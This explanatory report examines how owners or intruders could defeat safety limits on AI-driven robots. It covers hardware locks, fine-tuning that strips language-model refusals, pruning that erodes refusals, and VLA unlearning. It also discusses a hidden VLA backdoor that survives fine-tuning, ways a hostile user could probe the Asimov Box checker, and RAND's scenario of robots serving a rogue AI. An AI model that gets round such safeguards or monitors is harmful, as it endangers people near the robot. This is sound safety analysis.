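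But the protection ends at the motor controller. The motor has only copper windings, magnets and a position sensor, none of which can authenticate the controller, so a general-purpose drive board can run it once somebody has worked out its electrical properties. A maker could also design the battery to supply power only after receiving a key, but an owner could fit another battery, at some risk of fire.

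Toyota built a check of this kind into the power steering of its 2021 RAV4 Prime, which kept hobbyists from steering the car with their own driver-assistance computer. The check lasted between three and four years, until the researchers Willem Melching and Greg Hogan published a way to extract the keys from the steering unit in 2024.

Tags also prove only where a command came from. If an intruder exploits a program on the genuine computer, that computer will give the intruder's commands valid tags.

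Parts pairing extends such checks to other components. At the factory, the maker registers the serial number or key of each camera, hand and motor with one robot, and the robot rejects unregistered parts or restricts what they can do. A computer that rejects unknown parts can deter thieves from selling stolen robot arms and keep out badly made copies, but it doesn't stop an owner from replacing the computer itself, because the new one won't check. Only parts that reject unknown computers help against such a replacement. Phone makers have mostly had the computer check the parts, and this causes most of the trouble for repairers.

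### How long other locks lasted

Games consoles have the best-documented record, because their makers invest heavily in locks and thousands of skilled people try to break them.

| Machine | On sale | First significant public break | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | Mid-2002 | About half a year |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | Three to four years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | 2024, and only part of the system | Over ten years |
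| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months |

Hackers broke the Nintendo Switch's security by exploiting a flaw in the permanent start-up code of its Nvidia processor. Nintendo could correct the code in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold. Nvidia had used the same chip in the Jetson TX1, an early computer for robots and drones.

The Xbox One resisted hacking for a long time partly because it was carefully designed, and probably also because fewer people wanted to break it. From 2016, Microsoft let any owner switch the console to a developer mode that runs home-made software, so hobbyists who wanted only that had little reason to attack the console's protections. Sony, by contrast, stopped letting PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, a free operating system, in April 2010, after a hacker had used that option to reach protected memory. By December, the group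 fail0verflow had shown how to recover the key Sony used to sign its software.

Replacing the computer is less of a threat to a console maker than to a robot maker, though, because people want a console for its games, and a Switch with a different computer inside can't play them. People want a robot largely for its body, which is just as strong with any computer. Tractors and drones are more like robots in this respect.

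John Deere's tractors won't accept some replacement parts without the company's software. Vice's Motherboard reported that by 2017, American farmers were buying altered copies of that software from Ukraine. In 2022, a researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated full control of a Deere touchscreen computer after months of work. Deere's remote lock worked better against thieves. When Russian forces took about $5 million of machinery from a Deere dealer in Melitopol in 2022, someone disabled it remotely, according to CNN. It would not run when it reached Chechnya, though it could still be worth something as spare parts.

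The drone maker DJI began building no-fly zones into its software in 2013. By 2017, sellers were openly offering modifications that removed them. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of the enforced zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

These locks held for anywhere from six months to ten years. That can be valuable to a console maker, which earns much of its money from games in the first few years, but it is less useful for safety. If a household robot lasts ten years and its lock holds for four, the robot spends its last six years without an effective lock, unless the maker can repair the flaw in robots it has already sold.

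### Altering a model to remove its refusals

An owner may not need new hardware if the robot's computer accepts a different AI model. Language models refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to, and further training can undo this. The usual method is fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a small set of new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and others who needed only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals by accident.

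Several groups have tried to make weights that resist such retraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and discarded any result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full and convincing answer). Every model, including the defended ones, scored above 0.74 after at least one attack.

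Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in outside tests is several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also found that developers of the leading open-weight models rarely publish tampering tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only case it identifies in which a developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

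Other methods, called unlearning, try to remove dangerous knowledge instead of adding a refusal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics from the original training data is more robust, though it still calls safeguards for open-weight models immature.

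Filtering training data works less well for robot skills than for knowledge that is rare and hard to relearn, such as how to make a weapon. A maker can't filter out harmful pouring and keep useful pouring, because the robot makes the same movement whether it pours hot water into a cup or onto someone's hand. The maker could leave out all examples of knife use, but an owner could then teach the robot to use a knife by guiding its arm through a few dozen cuts.

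### Models that lose their caution when they shrink

Refusals can also disappear accidentally when engineers trim a model to fit a small computer. Bernstein (2025) explains in *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* that engineers often skip some of a model's internal layers to save power, and some of these layers turn out to matter for refusing. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, offered a remedy, working with LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. With layers missing, the model once gave detailed instructions for building a bomb in response to a harmless image and a malicious question.

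The underlying paper, *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024), traces the problem to the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Safety training normally uses the output of only one chosen layer, so the language model receives unfamiliar numbers when the output comes from a different layer. The researchers repeated the safety training with outputs from different layers, rewarding safe answers. Afterwards, LLaVA reliably refused dangerous questions even with much of its structure removed. This protects a maker that shrinks its own model, but it wasn't designed to withstand an owner who retrains the model to comply with dangerous requests.

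The effect of trimming on safety depends on the technique. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero, sharply reduced genuine refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) tested methods that discard parts of the image instead. Several made the models less safe without making them much less capable, but one family of methods cut the success rate of attacks from about 54% on the untrimmed model to 32%.

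### Has any of this worked in a VLA model?

These results concern models that produce text. Many models that move robots have no refusals to preserve. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated tasks that need the same movement but differ in danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They fine-tuned four VLA models on the safe versions only. As the models improved at these, they also carried out more of the dangerous versions. The team found the same pattern with π0 on a real arm. Adding examples in which the robot approaches and then withdraws taught the models to refuse, but they relied on superficial cues when the safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike.

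Pruning affects VLA models differently from chatbots. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights in the pruned layers of OpenVLA, and its success rate fell from 85.2% to zero. The share of episodes with a safety violation, such as a collision, rose from 33.4% to as much as 51.6%. The success rate of NaVILA, a navigation model, also fell to zero, and with one pruning method every episode was unsafe. A correction calculated from the original weights fully restored NaVILA's success rate and partly restored OpenVLA's. An owner who crudely pruned a VLA model would therefore probably get a clumsy robot rather than a capable one that would follow harmful orders.

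Makers can retrain a robot's AI model to suppress a particular skill. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took recordings of a forbidden task and replaced every movement with an instruction to hold still and keep the gripper as it was. They trained the model on these together with unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. To make the test harder, they let the original model begin the forbidden task before the retrained one took over. The original finished the task in 99.7% of trials and the retrained model in 1.3%, with no dropped objects. In two of the three groups of tasks, the retrained model still succeeded at 96.9% and 93.1% of the permitted ones.

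Other methods were weaker when the robot started partway through a task. Some models that never turned on a stove from a normal start did so almost every time after another model had begun the movement. An owner could exploit this by guiding the arm through the first half of a task by hand.

Editing weights directly can work too. The method in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) subtracts the change that learning a skill made to the weights. In the first test, it reduced three of four skills to zero and left the fourth unaffected. Presumably anyone who could calculate that change could also add it back. Ranjan and Polyzou's VLA-Forget edits selected parts of the model in stages. It is meant to withstand quantisation (storing weights at lower precision), which can revive behaviour that a model seemed to have lost. It reduced this recovery by 55% compared with other strong methods,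 but Ranjan and Polyzou warn that it should not count as certified erasure.

None of this shows resistance to a determined owner. Liu and colleagues' four research questions concern stopping, side effects and retained skills, not later retraining, and all their tests took place in simulation. An owner with recordings of the forbidden task could train the model on the original movements again. Some learned behaviour does last: *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that behaviour which an attacker had hidden in a VLA model survived ordinary fine-tuning in about 80% to 95% of trials. But those users didn't know about the behaviour and weren't trying to remove it. **Nobody seems to have shown a VLA model whose refusals survive deliberate retraining.**

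Making a model's weights tamper-resistant would also matter less for robots than for chatbots. A robot's owner can load a different model, so resistant weights would protect only the extra skill that the maker's model has over free ones.

### Whom else the locks stop

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took apart the three industrial robots in 2021 to argue for a right to repair, not to remove safety limits. They accuse robot makers of supplying spare parts only to certified companies and of changing parts to prevent reuse, and they see no technical reason for the UR3e's new plug. The security company Alias Robotics, which published the study, has an interest in the argument, but the findings support much of it.

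The researchers found more than 100 security flaws in two years, 17 of which received new public identifiers. On the MiR-100, a default password let an intruder switch off safety functions. They put an ordinary commercial firewall between the robot's main computer and its safety controller, which blocked the attack without any change to the maker's software. They also found that the microcontroller running the UR3's safety logic was not designed for safety-critical equipment, according to its datasheet. The newer UR3e used a more suitable chip. An owner could not have known about either chip without opening the controller.

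A robot that rejected unknown parts and computers might have prevented that repair. It would also make owners depend on the maker's prices and on the maker staying in business, as Moxie's owners discovered. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), which returns to the same three robots, argues that systematic teardowns improve the hardware as well as its security. Makers can fairly object that a badly repaired humanoid may fall on a child, but worn joints are dangerous too, and an owner who can't afford the official repair may keep using them.

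### Repair law in the United States and the EU

In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass a digital lock on copyrighted software, even on a machine they own. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The current ones run from October 2024 to October 2027 and let owners bypass locks to diagnose, maintain or repair devices designed mainly for consumers, which should include household robots. Other exemptions cover vehicles, farm machinery and good-faith security research. There is no general exemption for industrial equipment, so the owner of a factory robot arm has less legal protection than the owner of a household robot.

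The exemption for consumer devices defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. Replacing a robot's worn elbow qualifies, but removing a limit on its grip strength does not. The exemptions also cover only bypassing a lock, and selling a tool for doing so generally remains illegal. An owner may therefore have the right to make a repair but no lawful way to buy the tool for it.

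Several states go further by restricting parts pairing. Oregon was the first, with a 2024 law that covers consumer electronics made from 2025 on. Under that law, a maker may not use parts pairing to disable a working replacement part, reduce the device's performance or show misleading warnings. Colorado and Washington have since adopted similar rules. These laws were written with phones and computers in mind, and a court might have to decide how they apply when a humanoid robot rejects a motor controller for safety reasons.

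The EU's repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, forbids makers from obstructing repair through contracts, hardware or software unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. But it covers only listed products, such as washing machines, vacuum cleaners and phones, and the list adopted in 2024 did not include humanoids. Separate rules let makers of phones and tablets pair parts but require them to give professional repairers the software to complete a replacement, and regulators might treat pairing in robots the same way. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that copyright law allows a lawful buyer to decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct its errors.

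European law also pushes makers towards locks. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027 and covers industrial robots, requires makers to protect safety-relevant software against deliberate corruption. The machine must also record interventions in that software.

### Repair that keeps the limits

A robot could accept a new part based on a test instead of the maker's approval. Apple has moved in this direction with phones, and since 2024 owners have been able to calibrate many genuine replacement parts on the device. A household robot with a new elbow could move the joint through its range, measure its maximum force and stopping time, and register the part if the results were within limits. Anyone could then make the repair without contacting the maker or paying a fee. The test would work better against mistakes than sabotage, because a part designed to pass it and misbehave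 later would still be accepted.

If a part needs a key, the maker could be required to give independent repairers the same pairing tools as its own technicians, with each use recorded under the repairer's name. This would keep some control over who pairs a motor controller with a new computer, but it would also give hostile owners more people to bribe or impersonate. Each tool should therefore work only for the robot being repaired and expire within hours.

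For owners who want to run their own software, a robot could have an official unlocked mode, like the Xbox One's. Switching to it would erase the maker's keys and the family's recordings, end access to the maker's servers and turn on a light that other people in the room could recognise. Researchers could then study the machine lawfully, and fewer skilled people would have a reason to break the locks on other people's robots. This would be safe only if the robot's most important limits, such as how hard it can push, were enforced by parts that the unlocked computer could not change.

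## Limits that do not depend on the main computer

A motor can't turn faster than its windings, its gears and the battery's voltage allow, no matter which computer drives it. If the maker of the household robot fits a slow, weak motor in the elbow, the elbow will still be slow and weak after an owner replaces every program on the machine. A short arm and a light frame also set limits that software can't change. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to start with such solutions, designing hazards out where possible, before they add protective devices against the remaining risks and warn users about whatever is left.

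### What a weak body guarantees

When an arm hits somebody, its energy is

E = ½ m v²,

where m is the mass behind the blow and v is its speed. Suppose that the household robot's forearm, hand and a full mug together act like a mass of 4 kg. Suppose also that emptying the dishwasher means putting away 60 items, with two metres of hand movement for each.

| Top speed of the hand | Energy of a blow | Equivalent drop of a 1 kg bag of flour | Hand movement for one dishwasher load |
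|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 joules | 5 cm | 4 minutes |
| 2 m/s | 8 joules | 82 cm | 1 minute |

A blow at four times the speed carries sixteen times the energy. If the motors and gears make anything above 0.5 m/s impossible, the arm of a standing robot can't strike with more than about half a joule, even after an intruder has replaced all the software. Few families would mind that the robot takes three minutes longer with the dishwasher, but the lost speed would matter a great deal in a factory. Mantis Robotics (2026), an American company, sells an industrial arm that can carry 5 kg and move at up to 10 m/s. A full load at that speed would have 250 joules of kinetic energy.

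A slow arm can still crush somebody. Gears that cut a motor's speed to a quarter raise its force roughly fourfold, so the maker needs motors that are weak as well as slow. Limiting force reduces a robot's usefulness more than limiting speed does. Hands that can push with at most 100 newtons can lift about 10 kg, enough for a basket of laundry. Lifting 154 pounds (70 kg), as 1X says NEO can, takes nearly 700 newtons, and a robot would need much of that strength to help an old man out of his chair. The maker also has to account for peak force, because many electric motors can exceed their continuous rating several times for a few seconds before they overheat.

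Legs are harder to weaken than arms. A humanoid that starts to tip must quickly swing a foot forward, so legs too slow to kick anybody would probably be too slow to keep it upright. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China, although makers say they know of nobody seriously hurt by a humanoid.

The falling body is a bigger hazard than either limb. A 30-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 265 joules when it falls, over thirty times the energy of the faster blow in the table. Some humanoids now weigh about 90 kilograms, three times as much. The founder of Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80-kilogram 4NE1 collapses onto itself if it can't recover its balance. That should make a fall less dangerous when a knee joint breaks, but an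 intruder who controls the software could presumably prevent it. An intruder can't disable the protection a lighter frame gives, but a lighter frame holds a smaller battery and carries less.

Weak motors also do little when the danger lies in what the robot is holding. A hundred newtons behind a kitchen knife can kill.

An owner could install stronger motors, but the motors would have to fit the joints, and the gears and frame would have to withstand the extra force. Somebody has to do that work on each robot, whereas a program that removes a software limit can spread as a download.

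### What a safety controller can measure

A safety controller can stop a robot's arm before it reaches somebody, which the body alone can't do. This small, separate computer runs a short, fixed program that reads the joints' angles and speeds, the motor currents, the emergency stop button and any distance sensors. Many designs take each reading through two independent channels and treat a disagreement as a fault. The program compares the readings with stored limits many times a second. If a reading exceeds its limit, the controller brakes the motors or cuts their power through its own wiring, which the main computer can't override.

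The distance at which it must begin to stop the arm depends on speed. If the controller reacts in a time t, the arm slows down at a rate a, and a person is walking towards it at speed w, the two come closer by

D = w (t + v/a) + v t + v²/2a

before the arm is still. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 10 m/s² and a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, D is 82 cm for an arm moving at 2 m/s and 27 cm for one at 0.5 m/s. A slow arm can therefore keep working much closer to people.

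Mantis relies on this kind of control instead of a slow arm. It says its robot has 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in the most common industrial robots, and senses nearby objects and adjusts its speed to them. A testing company certified the functions to Performance Level d, which ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines as between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. If 100,000 household robots each worked four hours a day, a single function of this quality would fail dangerously between about 15 and 146 times a year across the fleet. These figures cover only random faults, and a person deliberately trying to make the controller fail is much more likely to succeed than these rates suggest.

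On a legged robot, a safe stop also needs the balancing software, which an intruder on the main computer can alter. A maker could give the safety controller its own balancing program, but the controller would then no longer be simple.

A safety controller cannot judge context. It can measure the angle of the wrist, the weight in the hand and the distance to the nearest person, but these readings may not show whether a cup or a hand is under the kettle. To tell them apart, the controller would need a camera and a model that recognises hands. Humanoid safety filters correct a movement before it reaches the motors, but Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that even for plain collisions, the filters' guarantees hold only if their settings suit the task and surroundings.

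Some companies are trying to make safety systems better at interpreting a robot's situation. Nvidia's new system for humanoids analyzes sensor data to decide whether the robot may keep working. Amit Goel, who directs the company's robotics ecosystem, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often and with much more context. This exchange probably makes the robot more useful, but an intruder in the main computer can falsify any information the safety system takes from it. Fort Robotics, based in Philadelphia, also uses sensors around the workspace, which are harder for an intruder on the robot to reach, but few homes have such sensors.

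The owner can reach the safety controller too. When researchers replaced the UR3e arm's controller with a hobbyist's computer, the arm lost all its safety functions. A manufacturer can make this harder by building the limits into every motor controller, so that an owner has to replace 23 boards to remove them.

### Princeton's Asimov Box

*Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, April 2026) presents a prototype checker, built at Princeton University, that judges what a robot is about to do without trusting the AI model that planned it. Princeton's Keller Center, which is supporting the project, says the aim is to prevent misuse "even in adversarial settings".

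The design comes from nuclear arms control, Glaser's field. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works, so the measuring equipment has two separated sides. In the system that Glaser and colleagues used as their model, the country under inspection supplies some parts and the inspectors supply the others.

In an ordinary robot with a language model, the model turns the user's request into commands and sends them to the motors. It is designed to be helpful, even if its developers have added safeguards. The Asimov Box puts this model on a "black side" and a checker on a "red side", with a one-way link that carries commands from black to red. The checker has the rules and receives the commands, but it never receives the user's prompt. It sometimes amends the commands before sending them to the motors.

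Hiding the prompt from the checker removes the usual way of deceiving an AI model. A user may get a dangerous request past the first model by claiming it is for a film, but the checker receives only the resulting plan, without that claim. The one-way link also keeps the reason for a rejection from the first model, which therefore can't use it to revise the plan and get past the checker.

The checker's algorithm, KnowDanger, begins by asking how sure it can be about what a plan means. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The developers first collect n past cases with known answers. For each, they record a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which is high when the model was badly wrong. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take as a threshold q the score in position

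(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

where α is the error rate they will accept. In a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q. If the new case resembles the old ones, then

P(the right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose there are 99 past cases, α is 10%, and the 90th score is 0.7. The checker keeps every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If a plan includes moving "the metal cube" and the model gives a 55% probability that the cube is aluminium, 40% that it is uranium and 5% that it is steel, the set contains aluminium and uranium. With two answers in the set, the result is too uncertain to act on. A robot using KnowNo, the 2023 method this step comes from, would ask a person for help.

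KnowDanger next consults a store of background knowledge to see whether only one of the answers is reasonable. If doubt remains, it considers a physical test and estimates the value of information, which Glaser and colleagues define as

the probability that the test changes the decision × the impact of that change.

The robot runs the test only if this value exceeds the penalty for running it. Say finishing the job correctly is worth 10 units and weighing the cube carries a penalty of 1. If there is a 60% chance that the weight will change the decision, the test is worth 6 units, so the robot should run it. A second weighing, with a 1% chance of changing the decision, would be worth only 0.1.

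The team demonstrated the system on Boston Dynamics' Spot, with an aluminium cube, a uranium cube, a scale, a Geiger counter and a shipping container. The user told the robot to put the metal cube in the container. The robot carries out a plan that is safe and certain. If the checker is uncertain, it orders a test, adds the result to its picture of the surroundings and checks the plan again. A solid aluminium cube five centimetres wide weighs about 0.34 kg and a uranium one about 2.4 kg, so a scale can easily tell them apart. Tungsten is about as dense as uranium, so distinguishing those two would require the Geiger counter. If the plan is unsafe or the checker can't verify it, the system drops it silently.

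### The owner and the box

The presentation gives no error rates, reports no trials with hostile users, and doesn't explain what would keep an owner from unplugging the box. In arms inspections, both sides attend, so a country that disconnects the equipment gives the inspectors good reason for suspicion. An owner alone in a garage could unplug the box without anyone noticing. The maker could have the motor controllers accept only commands that the box has approved, but an owner could get around this by replacing the controllers. The box is better suited to places where the person giving orders doesn't control the hardware, such as a hospital, a warehouse or a hire company.

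The statistical guarantee is also weaker against a hostile user, because it is an average over cases that resemble those used for calibration. If the set misses the right answer in 10% of ordinary cases, a user who tried seven plans at random would have a better than even chance of finding a miss. If the user then kept repeating that plan, the error rate for that user would be near 100%, while the average over ordinary users would hardly change. Not every miss is dangerous, since the wrong answer may also lead the checker to refuse. Calibrating on hostile cases would help against attacks of the same kind, but not necessarily against new ones. The silent drop slows such a search only a little, because the user can see that the robot hasn't moved.

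Physical tests are more reliable, because rewording a request doesn't change what a cube weighs. But they work only if the user can't tamper with the sensors and the danger doesn't change after the robot measures it. A thermometer can show that water is hot, but a child could put a hand under the spout a second after the robot checks that nobody is there.

Hiding the prompt from the checker can also hide evidence of danger. If someone asks for a powder in the milk "so that he never wakes up", the danger is clear only from the prompt. The checker sees a plan that contains only a powder and a glass, much like the orders in Asimov's story of the poisoned milk. A maker could run one checker that sees the prompt and another that doesn't, and let either refuse.

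### RAND's case for less capable robots

In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued for building robots with less capability. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. They warn that if it arrives, a single software update could make millions of robots serve an adversary. They consider threats from individuals who use hijacked robots to stalk or assault people, from groups that commit such crimes repeatedly, and from states or a rogue AI. In their worst example, robots, drones and driverless vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where a million people live or work and a third of US container capacity is at stake. They add that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

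Their central design principle is least functionality, borrowed from cybersecurity: a robot should have only the hardware and software that its job needs, and a maker should have to justify anything more. A hijacked robot vacuum can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. The paper's other proposals include these, set here against an owner who has opened the machine:

| Proposal | How it would work | What the owner could still do |
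|---|---|---|
| Least functionality | The maker leaves out unneeded sensors, joints, speed and strength | Add parts, one robot at a time |
| Limited on-board computing | The processor is too small to run an AGI model | Connect a bigger computer |
| Updates by wire | The robot accepts new software only at rest, at an authorised charging station | Replace the on-board computer |
| Authorised wireless control only | The robot ignores every radio signal except those from authorised controllers | Replace the radio |
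| Safe-shutdown receivers | A signal makes the robot avoid people first, then critical sites, and move to a safe place | Disconnect the receiver |

Vermeer and colleagues focus mainly on attackers who take over many robots remotely, and the list is a sensible defense against them. A household robot returns to its charger every day, so wired updates would delay an urgent software fix by hours at most. But a wired connection doesn't verify the updates sent through it, so an intruder on the maker's servers could still send a bad update to every charging station.

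Limiting a robot's computing also conflicts with restricting its radio, because a robot whose processor is too small for planning needs a permanent wireless connection to a server. RAND offers the proposals as examples to adapt to each setting, so a regulator wouldn't have to impose both limits on the same robot.

Greater capability makes a robot both more useful and more dangerous. Vermeer and colleagues find that few, if any, restrictions could apply in all settings without harming the economy, and in most settings they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. They would ban armed, generally capable robots with AGI from all civilian use, but otherwise prefer limits that depend on the place. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner could work in most homes and offices with little regulation but would be kept out of a military command centre.

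They also worry about enforcement. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban is necessary. Malicious builders would ignore it, and even honest ones might follow its wording in ways that defeat its purpose. Inspectors couldn't easily keep up with millions of machines. They recommend that institutions comparable to those overseeing aviation be set up now, while designs are still cheap to change.

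### European law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Webinar*, an autumn 2026 announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives that date. The regulation excludes some household appliances that other EU product laws cover, so lawyers may have to settle whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes is machinery or an appliance.

If a robot is machinery, its maker must protect both its safety-critical software and the hardware through which others could reach that software against "accidental or intentional corruption". Connecting another device must not create a hazard. The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep its record of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years.

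Another clause requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An owner who tampers with their own robot is arguably not a third party. The clause on corruption is not limited to third parties, but it requires only "adequate" protection and doesn't define "adequate". A maker could plausibly argue that a lock is adequate even if a skilled owner can break it in a month.

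Under the Regulation's rules for mobile machines, an autonomous machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. A maker who left collision avoidance to its servers would break that rule. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to safety, and where the law requires such supervision, the machine must not operate without it. Remote-controlled machines must stop if no valid signal arrives within a set time, which amounts to a very short lease. The Regulation also normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors once it has stopped. For a standing humanoid, the maker would have to use an exception that allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors the stop.

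A safety controller that uses machine learning faces more scrutiny. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that an independent body must assess any machine that relies on machine learning for a safety function. The Regulation itself refers more narrowly to "self-evolving behaviour", so a model that stops learning before the sale might not need this assessment.

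The detailed duties for such AI are still missing. In 2026, the EU stopped applying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems directly to machinery. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, explains that this spares makers two separate assessments of the same machine. Equivalent requirements must be added to the Machinery Regulation and apply from 2 August 2028, according to an official memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, European trade unionists object to the two-year gap. Their objection is reasonable for AI-specific duties such as data quality, although the Regulation's general safety rules will apply in the meantime.

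The Cyber Resilience Act applies to more products in the home. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* explains that it covers almost any hardware or software product and its remote data processing, which would include a household robot and the server that plans its actions. Once the Act applies in full on 11 December 2027, makers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, check components from other suppliers and document their work. The technical standards that would let makers of some important products certify themselves weren't ready in October 2026.

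Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. According to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker must notify the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The malicious software on Energize Lab's server in March 2026 would probably have been reportable had the rules applied then. Azdoufal's discovery of open flaws might not have been, because a researcher who reports a flaw isn't an attacker exploiting it.

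### Standards for robots that can fall

Safety standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often require them. ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, but it was written for robot arms and their workplaces. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories.

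A humanoid in a factory therefore has no safety standard of its own. The committee draft for legged and other self-balancing robots is meant to fill that gap. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of A3, an American automation trade association, says that the industry couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is. The committee instead defined the group as robots that can fall when they lose power. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the draft and hope to publish it around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version as in preparation.

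李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reports that the first published international standard for legged robots tests how well a robot copes with stairs, slopes and obstacles, and how well it perceives its surroundings and makes decisions. A robot could do very well on all of these tests and still injure somebody when it loses power.

The closest standard for a household humanoid is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers both personal and commercial use and accounts for physical contact with people. A new edition, due to replace the 2014 one, is in its final approval stage. There is more research to draw on for collisions than for tampering. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with cybersecurity or standards.
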